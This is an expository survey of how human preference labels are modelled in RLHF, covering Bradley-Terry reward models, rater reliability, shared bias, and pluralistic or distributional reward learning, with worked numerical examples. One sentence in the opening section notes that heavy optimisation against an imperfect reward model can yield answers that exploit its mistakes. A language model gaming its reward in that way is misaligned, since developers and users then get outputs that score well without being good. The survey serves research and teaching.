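# Separating what raters perceive from what they prefer in human feedback data

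## What a preference label records

Preference data are records of people's judgments about an AI system's outputs, most often a choice between two answers to the same question. Companies and researchers use these data to train language models and to compare finished models. The people who make the judgments, called raters here and annotators or labelers in many papers, often disagree. One rater may have noticed a mistake that another missed, or both may have noticed the same things but cared about them differently. The recorded choices, called labels, don't show which of these caused the disagreement. A developer would want to correct the missed mistake, but might want to keep the difference in what people care about.

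### From choices to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard procedure for turning labels into model behavior. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages that start after a language model has learned to predict text. First, developers fine-tune the model on example answers that people wrote. Next, they have models produce several answers to each prompt (the user's question or request), ask raters which answer is better, and use the labels to train a separate reward model that predicts how good people will judge an answer to be. In the last stage, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model toward answers with higher scores. A penalty keeps the language model close to its fine-tuned version, because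 optimizing heavily for an imperfect reward model's scores can produce answers that exploit its mistakes.

The usual reason for asking people to compare answers rather than write them, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. The resulting label is relative, so a rater can prefer the less wrong of two wrong answers. Raters often get a graded scale, such as five points from "A is much better" through a tie to "B is much better", but developers commonly reduce the result to a binary signal before training. As Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank*, a binary choice records which answer the rater preferred but not how strongly.

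The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Let A and B be two outputs for the same prompt. The reward model gives each output a single number, r(A) or r(B), that stands for its quality. The probability that a rater chooses A is modeled as P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 for A gives about 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding 10 to both leaves the probability unchanged.

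The formula allows raters to disagree, but it uses the same r for every rater, so it treats any split between them as chance. Suppose three of four raters choose A. A model that fit this one pair exactly would give A a probability of 0.75, which means r is about 1.1 higher for A than for B. The difference would be the same whether all four raters mildly preferred A and one chose B by chance, or three strongly preferred A and the fourth strongly preferred B.

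Even a single label can leave the rater's reasons unclear. In an example Liu and colleagues take from the PRISM dataset, a user asked who the president of South Africa was. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and suggested checking recent sources. The rater preferred the longer answer. The rater may have known that Zuma had left office, but someone who didn't know who was president might have made the same choice because the fuller answer seemed more trustworthy or because they welcomed the advice to check.

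### Perceiving and weighing

*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) splits a preference judgment into two stages. In the first, perception, a rater compares the two outputs on separate attributes, such as accuracy, detail or harmfulness. In the second, the rater weighs those differences against each other and makes an overall choice. The paper mainly studies language models that act as judges, but it also includes judgments from a small group of people, and the same split applies easily to human raters.

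The vector d_j holds the differences that rater j perceives, with one number per attribute, always A minus B. The vector w_j holds rater j's priorities, the weight that each attribute carries in the overall judgment. The score w_j·d_j is the sum of the differences, each multiplied by its weight. The rater chooses A if the score is positive and B if it is negative. Cao and colleagues fit a probabilistic version, in which the probability of choosing A is σ(b_j + w_j·d_j) and the constant b_j allows for a lean toward one side that the attributes do not explain. They treat the weights as a description of a judge's choices and make no claim about the process inside the judge.

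Suppose three raters compare two outputs. Output A is detailed but contains a false claim, while output B is short and correct. We can write A's differences from B as (accuracy, detail). Anyone who reads both outputs carefully perceives (−1, +1), meaning that A is less accurate but more detailed.

| Rater | Perceived differences d_j | Priorities w_j | Score w_j·d_j | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
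| 1 | (−1, +1) | (2, 1) | −2 + 1 = −1 | B |
| 2 | (0, +1) | (2, 1) | 0 + 1 = +1 | A |
| 3 | (−1, +1) | (1, 2) | −1 + 2 = +1 | A |

Rater 2 has the same priorities as rater 1 and chose A only because the false claim went unnoticed. Rater 3 saw the false claim but chose A anyway for its detail, so raters 2 and 3 gave the same label. If someone pointed out the error to all three, rater 2's perceived differences would become (−1, +1), the score would drop to −1, and rater 2 would switch to B. Rater 3, who already knew about the error, would stay with A. If the raters were instead told to count accuracy twice as heavily as detail, rater 3 would switch to B, and rater 2, still unaware of the error, would stay with A.

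Two of the three original labels favor A, the output with the false claim, so a Bradley-Terry reward model fit to this pair alone gives A a reward about 0.7 higher than B's. Once rater 2 learns of the error, two of the three labels favor B and the lead reverses, even though no rater's priorities have changed.

Bradley-Terry is a special case of the two-stage model. In the simplest reward model that Liu and colleagues describe, the reward is a weighted sum of features that a language model extracts from the text. The difference r(A) − r(B) is therefore one list of weights times one list of feature differences. This has the same form as w_j·d_j but without the j, because the model uses a single set of priorities and a single set of perceptions for all raters.

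Perception also involves inference. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, draw on the lens model from the psychology of judgment, in which people infer qualities they cannot observe directly, such as informativeness, from cues. In a chatbot's answer, the cues might include length, formatting or the wording of a refusal. Two attentive raters can therefore arrive at different d_j from the same text.

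### What else enters a label

A rater who half suspects that a claim is false still has to decide whether to count it as an error, and raters differ in how much suspicion they require. With the same level of suspicion, one rater records an accuracy difference of −1 and another records 0.

Raters may also answer different questions. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who wrote "Pretend you are a postgresql server", PostgreSQL being a database program. One output described the server's strengths in the first person, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next. Both are fair readings of the request, and a rater's choice depends on which one the rater had in mind. Lambert, in *Lecture 8* of a course that accompanies the textbook, lists whether raters follow their instructions or their own values among the field's open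 questions. Those instructions also vary between projects. Buyers of commercial data usually agree with the vendor on long instructions, including which qualities come first. For the dataset in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), however, 3,603 raters in five countries were told to follow their own opinion rather than an outside rubric. When raters do follow a rubric, the weights an analyst recovers from their labels partly reflect the priorities of whoever wrote it.

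A preference label also records occasion noise, the variation in one rater's judgments of the same item at different times. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of the 75, or 68%. Consistency was higher when they had first rated their choice "much better" (34 of 46) than when they had rated it "slightly better" (17 of 29). The sample is small, and some of the changes may have been to a tie rather than to the other answer. But the participants were judging answers to their own questions, so uncertainty about what another user wanted cannot explain the changes. Occasion noise can affect either what raters perceive or what they prefer. A rater may spot an error one day and miss it another, or may be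 less patient with long answers on some days.

### Three datasets

Much of the evidence on disagreement comes from three public datasets. One of them, MultiPref, contains 10,461 pairs of answers from six models, according to *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026). Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale, which let them rate either answer as significantly or slightly better, or call a tie.

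In *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024) had at least three raters score each answer on its own, from 0 to 4, for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The raters came from a pool of about 1,000 people in the United States. The main release merges their scores and omits the roughly 10% of samples on which they differed most about helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues later published the individual labels, including those for the omitted samples.

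*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations between 1,500 people born in 75 countries and 21 models, on topics the participants chose. They rated up to four answers to each of their opening prompts, without guidelines on what makes an answer good, using a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect" that the researchers stored as a score from 1 to 100. A rater ID links each rating to a profile that includes how much the person said various attributes matter, but only one person rated each item.

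### What most public data leave out

According to Zhang and colleagues, before the individual labels for MultiPref and HelpSteer2 were released, public preference datasets either had one rater per item or merged several raters' labels into one. Disagreement between raters can't appear in a single rater's label, and merging labels hides it. Without rater IDs, nobody can check whether a person who chose the more detailed answer on one item also did so on others, a pattern that would suggest a lasting priority.

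Collecting more anonymous labels does not show why they split. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that anonymous two-way choices reveal the average lean toward A or B but, except when everyone agrees, nothing about the source of a split. If the labels for a pair divide evenly, (1) every rater may be undecided and choosing at random, (2) half may always choose A and the other half always B, or (3) all may consider the answers tied and pick one because the form requires it. The anonymous data are the same in all three cases. Asking the same people again would expose the second case, because each rater would repeat their first choice, and offering a "tie" option would expose the third.

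Neither remedy would distinguish rater 2 from rater 3 in the example above, because both would choose A again if asked, and neither would call it a tie. To tell them apart, a researcher needs evidence of what each one perceived, which an overall choice does not provide.

Researchers have interpreted disagreement among raters in four main ways. Some treat it as error around a shared right answer and expect averaging over enough raters to remove it. Others treat it as a real difference in values that a reward model should preserve. A third group uses signal detection theory, the study of how people pick out faint signals, and attributes disagreement to differences in what raters can detect and in how much evidence they need before they report it. The most skeptical researchers doubt that many labels express a settled preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports,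 for example, that one PRISM rater scored the same neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

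## The view that disagreement is error and should be averaged out

Developers usually pool the labels of many raters into one target, such as the majority choice or a single fitted reward. This makes sense if the raters all judge by the same standard and sometimes make mistakes. When the mistakes are independent, meaning that one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, they tend to cancel out as the number of raters grows.

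### Why more labels can help

Suppose one of two answers is better, and each of five raters independently has a 70% chance of choosing it. The majority is right if at least three raters are right. Exactly three are right with probability 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² ≈ 0.309, where 10 is the number of ways to pick three raters out of five. Exactly four are right with probability 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 ≈ 0.360, and all five with probability 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.168. Adding these, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With 11 such raters, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and with 25, 98%.

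The French mathematician Condorcet published this argument about juries in 1785. It works only if each rater is right more than half the time. If each has only a 40% chance of being right, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding raters makes the result worse.

Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that whether to average out disagreement depends on the raters' role. If they provide evidence about a fact, such as whether a statement is true, Condorcet's reasoning can justify using the majority label. If they stand in for the developer and apply its policy, the developer can also treat disagreement as noise, because the target is the developer's own view. But if the question is what a community finds offensive, the developer needs to know how many people hold each view, and a majority label discards that information.

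### Estimating each rater's error rates

A majority vote counts a careful rater and a careless one equally. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents an alternative for medical records, where observers make errors and the correct answers are unknown. The method estimates each observer's error rates from the recorded answers alone.

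An analyst who doesn't know the raters' accuracies can infer them from how often the raters agree. Suppose rater 1 is right 90% of the time and raters 2 and 3 are each right 60% of the time, whichever of the two answers is better. Raters 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of items. Raters 1 and 3 also agree on 58%, while raters 2 and 3 agree on 52%. If errors are independent and every rater beats chance, only one set of accuracies fits these agreement rates.

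In practice, the method alternates between two steps:

1. Starting from a provisional answer for each item, such as the majority label, estimate how often each rater departs from it.
2. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each possible answer, then return to step 1 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose three raters independently compare answers A and B. Rater 1 picks the better answer 90% of the time, and the other two each pick it 60% of the time. Rater 1 chooses A and the other two choose B. If A is better, these three labels have probability 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, they have probability 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. With no prior reason to favor either answer, the probability that A is better is 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, even though the majority chose B.

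Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply this method to preference pairs. They estimate how likely each rater is to choose A, B or a tie for each possible true preference, so their estimates show when a rater avoids taking sides by calling too many ties. They assume every pair has a "latent true preference", although they describe it as a statistical summary of conflicting labels rather than the one objectively correct answer. In training, they then give more weight to pairs on which reliable raters agree, so a 3-to-2 vote no longer counts as much as a 5-to-0 vote.

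Estimating each rater's error rates separately, as Dawid-Skene does, helps most when raters make some kinds of mistake more than others. In a simulation with three raters per item, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that majority voting recovered 85.4% of the correct labels and Dawid-Skene recovered 88.7%. When error rates depended on the item's true category, majority voting recovered 79.4% and Dawid-Skene 88.1%.

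### Adding reliability to the reward model

Bradley-Terry models can also allow for unreliable raters. One way is to multiply the difference in rewards by a number β_j that stands for the reliability of rater j:

P(A over B) = σ(β_j(r(A) − r(B)))

If A's reward is higher by 1, a rater with β_j = 1 chooses A 73% of the time. The figure is 88% for β_j = 2, 62% for β_j = 0.5 and 50% for β_j = 0. A rater with a negative β_j tends to choose the worse answer. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) explains that a rater with a very small reliability parameter chooses almost at random and so has little influence on the model's scores.

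*Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (Aczel, Theis and Wattenhofer, 2025) describes a variant in which each rater follows the shared scores with probability q and otherwise flips a coin. When one answer is far better, a rater with a low but positive β_j will still nearly always choose it, while a rater with q = 0.5 will get it wrong a quarter of the time. The β_j version therefore suits raters who struggle with close calls, and the q version suits raters who sometimes don't pay attention. Both versions estimate reliability by comparing a rater's choices with scores fitted to everyone's choices, so a rater who is often right when the others are wrong can look unreliable.

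The scale heterogeneity model replaces β_j with a function β(x) of the rater's context x. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) fitted it to 42,306 pairs from PRISM, with x including characteristics such as age, education, English fluency and familiarity with language models. Doubling every reward and halving every β would leave the probabilities unchanged, so they fixed the effect of one characteristic in advance to set the scale.

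Liu, Lu and Sun estimated higher reliability for people somewhat familiar with language models (+0.203 relative to a baseline group) and lower reliability for people unsure whether they had used one directly (−0.079). Fluent English made almost no difference (+0.009). They interpret these numbers as differences in rationality. But PRISM has one rater per item, and its raters received no guidelines, so the estimates measure only how well a shared reward predicts each group's choices. Whether researchers can distinguish low reliability from different priorities using labels alone is a separate problem.

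The fitted model also gives a rater the same reliability on a medical question as on a request for a poem. *The Expertise Problem* (2022) had already argued that reliability depends on both the rater and the part of the task they are judging.

All these methods treat something as fixed across raters:

| Method | What can differ between raters | What they share |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Nothing | The right label for each item |
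| Dawid-Skene | How often they make each kind of error | The right label for each item |
| Bradley-Terry with β_j | How closely their choices follow the reward | The reward r |
| Bradley-Terry with random guessing | How often they guess | The reward r |
| Scale heterogeneity | Reliability, depending on context | The reward r |

In the two-stage model from the previous section, β_j multiplies all of a rater's priorities by the same number. Weights of (2, 1) for accuracy and detail can become (4, 2) or (1, 0.5), but never (1, 2). Such a model can therefore represent Rater 3, who cared more about detail than accuracy, only as an unreliable judge of the shared reward.

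### Reducing noise through task design

Developers can also prevent some errors before they reach the data. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, define noise as unwanted variation that obscures an item's true label. They recommend clear instructions, training, practice rounds and short tasks to limit fatigue. A pilot study can show whether people disagree because the instructions are ambiguous or because the task calls for personal judgment.

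They also warn against defining vague concepts too rigidly. They describe how researchers at UCLA worked hard to make raters agree about violence on television. The researchers succeeded, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the action series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a classification that few viewers would accept.

Good design doesn't always produce agreement, either. Kraus and Kroll asked people whether questions from PRISM called for a subjective or value-based answer. They gave participants an example and a practice question, and excluded the six of 86 who failed an attention check. Agreement among the remaining 80 was only 0.21 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They had chosen questions on which two automatic classifiers disagreed, so these were hard cases.

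### When raters share an error

The 84% figure holds only if the raters err independently. If all five misread the same items in the same way, the majority is wrong 30% of the time, the same as a single rater.

Partly shared errors also limit what pooling can do. Suppose raters are right 80% of the time on most items, but one item in five contains a confident false claim that each rater has only a 30% chance of spotting. Each rater is right 70% of the time overall, but a majority of five is now right 79% of the time. With very many raters the figure approaches 80%, because the majority gets almost every misleading item wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, as the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the share of cases in which a voter is more likely to be wrong than right.

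Shared errors can mislead the Dawid-Skene method too. In the earlier example, suppose raters 2 and 3 are still right 60% of the time but make most of their mistakes together, so that they agree on 90% of items. An analyst who assumed independent errors would estimate their accuracy at about 95% each, and rater 1's at about 59% instead of the true 90%. *JABER* (Yang, Liwang and colleagues, 2026) proves that methods that assume independent errors can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label when a shared bias persists.

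People do make errors in the same direction. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, gave models hidden instructions to answer either assertively or cautiously, then asked crowdworkers to mark errors in the answers. For comparison, the researchers carefully labeled 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The labeling setup was much like that of an earlier part of the study, where the researchers took the most common of four labels per answer, so pooling did not remove the bias.

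Inattention is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In that earlier part, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters an answer written for a different prompt, and raters scored it below the proper answer over 97% of the time. Raters also marked these answers as less factual, although told to judge factuality regardless of the prompt. A bad overall impression seems to have affected how they judged the facts.

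An assertive tone is a poor guide to how certain a model is. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (2024) used an automatic measure of assertiveness that correlated fairly well with people's ratings (0.55), but only at 0.064 with the models' internal certainty.

The labeling task can also introduce shared errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed AI-suggested labels. When they had to correct every label they marked as wrong, they made fewer corrections and left more errors in place. People with more favorable views of AI also missed more errors, although over half of the participants did not answer the attitude survey. Bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference.

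### The rater-state hypothesis

Raters might also share an error because they work under the same conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that sustained stress or distressing material could change which answers raters prefer. They write the reward as r(A | s), where s is the rater's state, such as calm or distressed. The probability that a rater in state s chooses A is then

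p_s = σ(r(A | s) − r(B | s))

A reward model trained on pooled labels learns from the average of p_s over all the states in the data. In the simplest case, a fraction f of the labels comes from raters in a shifted state, which changes the probability of choosing A from p₀ to p₀ + δ. The average is

p̄ = (1 − f)p₀ + f(p₀ + δ) = p₀ + fδ

If p₀ = 0.5, f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, the average is 0.53, and a reward model that fits it exactly scores A about 0.12 higher than B. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would only measure the 0.53 more precisely. Training the language model can then enlarge the effect. In their formula, the odds of producing A rather than B rise by a factor of exp(0.12/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. For λ = 0.1, the factor is about 3.3.

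Shared conditions also reduce how much information each extra label adds. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters working in groups of 200 provide about as much information as 48 independent raters if labels within a group have a correlation of 0.1. The 0.1 is illustrative, since nobody has measured this correlation directly among RLHF raters. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured AI judges and found that nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items; if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected.

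The hypothesis is plausible but has no direct evidence yet. Reports of psychological strain come mainly from content moderation and safety labeling, not from preference ranking. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose an audit to test whether models respond to distressing prompts with unusually strong emotional validation, and a pilot study to check that their measures work. Even a positive result would not show that the raters' state was the cause. Establishing the cause would require controlled experiments or records of individual raters' work, which companies generally keep private.

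### Expert checks and models of shared bias

Defenders of pooling can reply that shared errors are a measurement problem with known remedies. If there is a common standard, people who know it better can check a sample of the labels. In *Play Favorites* (2025), a more experienced team labeled 210 randomly chosen outputs, and the regular raters' labels matched theirs 91% of the time on average. Comparing judges' answers with trusted labels can also reveal which judges make the same mistakes, as *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows for AI judges.

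Better statistical models can use this kind of information. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley-Terry model for how well a rater can probably judge the outputs. In a setting where raters were likely to make mistakes, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did. Yang and colleagues jointly estimate the probability of a shared bias and the probability that a label is correct. Their system can then request a fresh label or a final ruling instead of asking more people to confirm the existing one. In their experiments, tracking how the two probabilities depend on each other reduced the expected cost of errors and checking by an average of 4.65%, compared with tracking them separately.

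These models still need evidence from outside the vote. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) proves that when errors are positively correlated, every rule that uses only the votes has a minimum error rate above zero, however large the committee. Yang and colleagues' guarantee of the best decisions holds only if the developer already knows how the bias affects raters. Experts may share the crowd's biases or know too little themselves. *Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reanalyzed earlier successes in having people check AI outputs and found that the checkers had probably benefited from knowing things the models didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models improve.

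Expert checks work best on questions of fact. In the example from the previous section, pointing out the false claim would change rater 2's choice but not rater 3's. An expert could call rater 3's choice a mistake only if the developer had already decided how to weigh accuracy against detail.

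## The view that disagreement reflects different values and should be preserved

Many requests to a chatbot have no single best answer. In *Beyond the Binary*, Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024) give the example of a user who asks for the best season of the year. One person may prefer an answer that names fall and another an answer that names summer, and neither is mistaken. Researchers who want to preserve disagreement argue that a single reward is the wrong target for such requests because it ranks one answer above the other for everybody, so one group's taste decides what all users get.

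Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *Position*, call this kind of legitimate disagreement "human label variation" and distinguish it from annotation errors, such as misread instructions or misclicked labels, which better training and clearer interfaces can reduce. Raters may differ in how they weigh accuracy, brevity, empathy or tone. Xu and colleagues argue that datasets should keep these differences because pluralism is valuable in itself, whether or not it improves a model's performance. They ask developers to recruit raters who reflect the people a system will serve, and to publish each rater's labels. They acknowledge that variation is hard to tell from error in practice.

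### Several acceptable answers

Padmakumar and colleagues tested how well a widely used reward model handles open-ended requests. For 150 pairs of answers, three people estimated how many out of ten people would prefer each answer. The reward model's predictions correlated with these estimates at 0.80 when the prompt had one correct answer and at 0.57 when it had several. The estimates may differ from what a survey of users would find.

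In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked people directly whether more than one answer was acceptable. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence. The Federation of Malaya became independent in 1957, and Malaysia, which also included Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore, formed in 1963. Either year can be a reasonable answer, depending on which event the user means.

In the study, 20 Malaysian participants judged answers to 107 prompts about topics such as religion, language and work. Each prompt was shown with three answers to three participants, who marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. For 79% of the prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by two or more participants. A system that kept only the most popular answer would discard the others. For a prompt about using Malay in a private company, for instance, all three participants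 accepted an answer with practical workplace advice, and two also accepted an answer that explained the tension between a national language and office norms.

The participants marked 625 of 963 answers (65%) as acceptable. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The 79% figure is therefore not enough to show that the accepted answers express distinct points of view. The written reasons are better evidence of distinct views, but Chua and colleagues present only selected examples.

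Accepting several answers is also different from disagreeing about them. Participants accepted more than one answer in 225 of the 321 cases in which they judged a prompt. Two people who would be content with either of two answers might still choose differently if they had to pick a single winner. Chua and colleagues also warn that a forced choice can have the opposite effect, producing a clear winner that the participants' own judgments don't support.

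### The Diverging Preferences study

The most detailed evidence for this view comes from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., 2024; final version 2025). Zhang and colleagues studied the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets and counted a pair of answers as contested if raters disagreed about which was better. They left out pairs on which every rater called a tie or had only a slight preference. Because HelpSteer2 raters scored each answer separately, they treated a one-point difference in helpfulness as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

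By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were contested. In 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, some raters significantly preferred one answer while others significantly preferred the other. Agreement was measured with weighted kappa, which counts larger differences between labels more heavily. On this scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, MultiPref scored 0.268 and HelpSteer2 scored 0.389.

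To find out why raters disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read 100 randomly chosen contested pairs from each dataset and developed a list of ten causes, grouped into four classes. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages below add up to more than 100.

| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The request allows several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
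| Style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | False claims and other faults | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from "individual predilections" rather than raters' errors. If they are right, a reward model should favor one answer strongly when raters agree and only weakly, or not at all, when raters are split.

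The reward models they tested did not do this. One model, trained on raters' pooled helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when raters agreed on a winner, and still 1.34 points apart when raters significantly preferred opposite answers. The gap was 0.86 when most raters called a tie. Training on every rater's label instead of a pooled one did not solve the problem.

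On MultiPref, the language model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested also named a winner in 76% of pairs where raters were sharply divided, compared with 73% of pairs where they agreed. Picking winners on contested pairs can penalize cautious behavior. In a small sample from WildBench, a benchmark that uses AI judges, a model responded to six ambiguous prompts by asking the user for clarification, and its response lost in five of the six cases.

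### How ordinary training counts votes

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) show what a Bradley-Terry model learns when raters have different preferences. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a label but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity. They prove that when there is hidden context, the model ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by how often voters prefer it to the others. The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair equally likely to appear.

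Suppose five raters compare a short, a medium and a long answer. Three like brevity and rank them short, medium, long. The other two want some detail and rank them medium, long, short. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each row's answer to each column's.

| Answer | Over short | Over medium | Over long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Medium | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
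| Long | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The short answer beats each of the others by three votes to two, but the medium answer has the best average rank. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives the medium answer a reward about 0.3 higher than the short one. It predicts that 58% of raters prefer medium to short, but 60% actually prefer short to medium. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known property of the Borda count, which can fail to choose an option that beats every other head-to-head. The outcome isn't obviously bad, since nobody ranked the medium answer last, but the developer may not realize that training a model this way involves choosing a voting rule.

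Raters can also manipulate a Borda count. If the three who like brevity pretended to prefer the long answer to the medium one, the short answer would win with an average of 60%, against 50% for long and 40% for medium.

Comparisons also don't record how much an answer matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Suppose the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of users who need it and costs everyone else 1 point. The average benefit is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points, so including it would help overall. But 80% of the labels favor leaving it out, so the reward model learns to favor answers without it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average benefit from comparisons alone.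 They also note that giving more weight to intense preferences could be dangerous if the people who hold them are extreme.

If hidden context adds the same kind of independent random variation to every answer, the ranking learned from pooled feedback generally matches the ranking by average benefit. The learned ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people much more than others.

### Rewards with a spread

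One way to preserve disagreement is to predict a range of rewards for each answer instead of a single number. In the first version of distributional preference learning, the reward for A follows a bell curve with mean μ_A and standard deviation σ_A, which measures its spread. The probability of choosing A is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve falls below z. If A's mean is 1 higher than B's and both standard deviations are 0.5, raters choose A 92% of the time. If both are 2, the figure falls to 64%. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed set of reward levels, so it can represent two groups with opposite views as two separate peaks.

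Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on a dataset from the AI company Anthropic. For half the pairs of answers, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest one, and for the other half, the less harmful one. The reward model's input did not include which question a rater had answered. To measure the effect of this hidden context, the researchers calculated r², the share of variation in reward that the answers explain. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the two combined.

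The researchers then used the spread to penalize answers that some raters would strongly dislike, scoring each answer by the bottom 1% of its predicted distribution. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful behavior, a standard reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer higher 25% of the time. With the penalty, the version that uses fixed reward levels did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

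In that experiment, the hidden difference between raters was which question they had answered, not their values. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count inconsistent and irrational choices as hidden context. A developer can therefore treat a wide spread as a sign that something is missing from the model, but can't tell from the spread what it is.

Zhang and colleagues developed a version that also uses the strength of each preference. In their model, a difference in reward of less than 0.5 means a tie, a difference from 0.5 to 1.5 means a slight preference, and anything larger means a significant one. If two answers have the same mean reward and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of 0.5, the model predicts that about 68% of raters will call a tie and almost none will have a significant preference. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call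 a tie and 23% will significantly prefer each answer. A model that assigns each answer a single value would give both answers the same reward in either case.

Zhang and colleagues used AUROC to measure how well their models identified contested pairs. AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen contested pair as more divisive than a randomly chosen pair that raters agreed on, so chance is 0.5. On MultiPref, the new model scored 0.615, compared with 0.458 for Bradley-Terry trained on majority labels. On HelpSteer2, a model that predicts the full distribution of helpfulness scores reached 0.648, compared with about 0.49 for the standard models. Both gains were about 0.16, but the standard models scored slightly below chance, so the new ones still made many mistakes.

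*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) allows these distributions to have several peaks and finds that its model predicts several peaks more often on HelpSteer2 examples with stronger disagreement. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses additional labels of each answer's rough quality to determine a bell curve's mean and spread, because comparisons alone can't. For example, if A's mean score is 1 higher than B's and the combined standard deviation is 1, raters prefer A 84% of the time, which is the same rate as when the lead and the standard deviation are both 2.

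*Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trains an AI judge to predict the share of people who would choose each answer. The training score is 1 − (p − y)², where p is the predicted share preferring B and y is 1 if a rater chose B and 0 otherwise. If 70% of people prefer B, the judge earns the highest average score by predicting 0.7. This works with only one label per pair, and 50,000 pairs with one label each produced a better judge than 5,000 pairs with ten. But the labels came from an AI model playing different personas, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would predict human disagreement.

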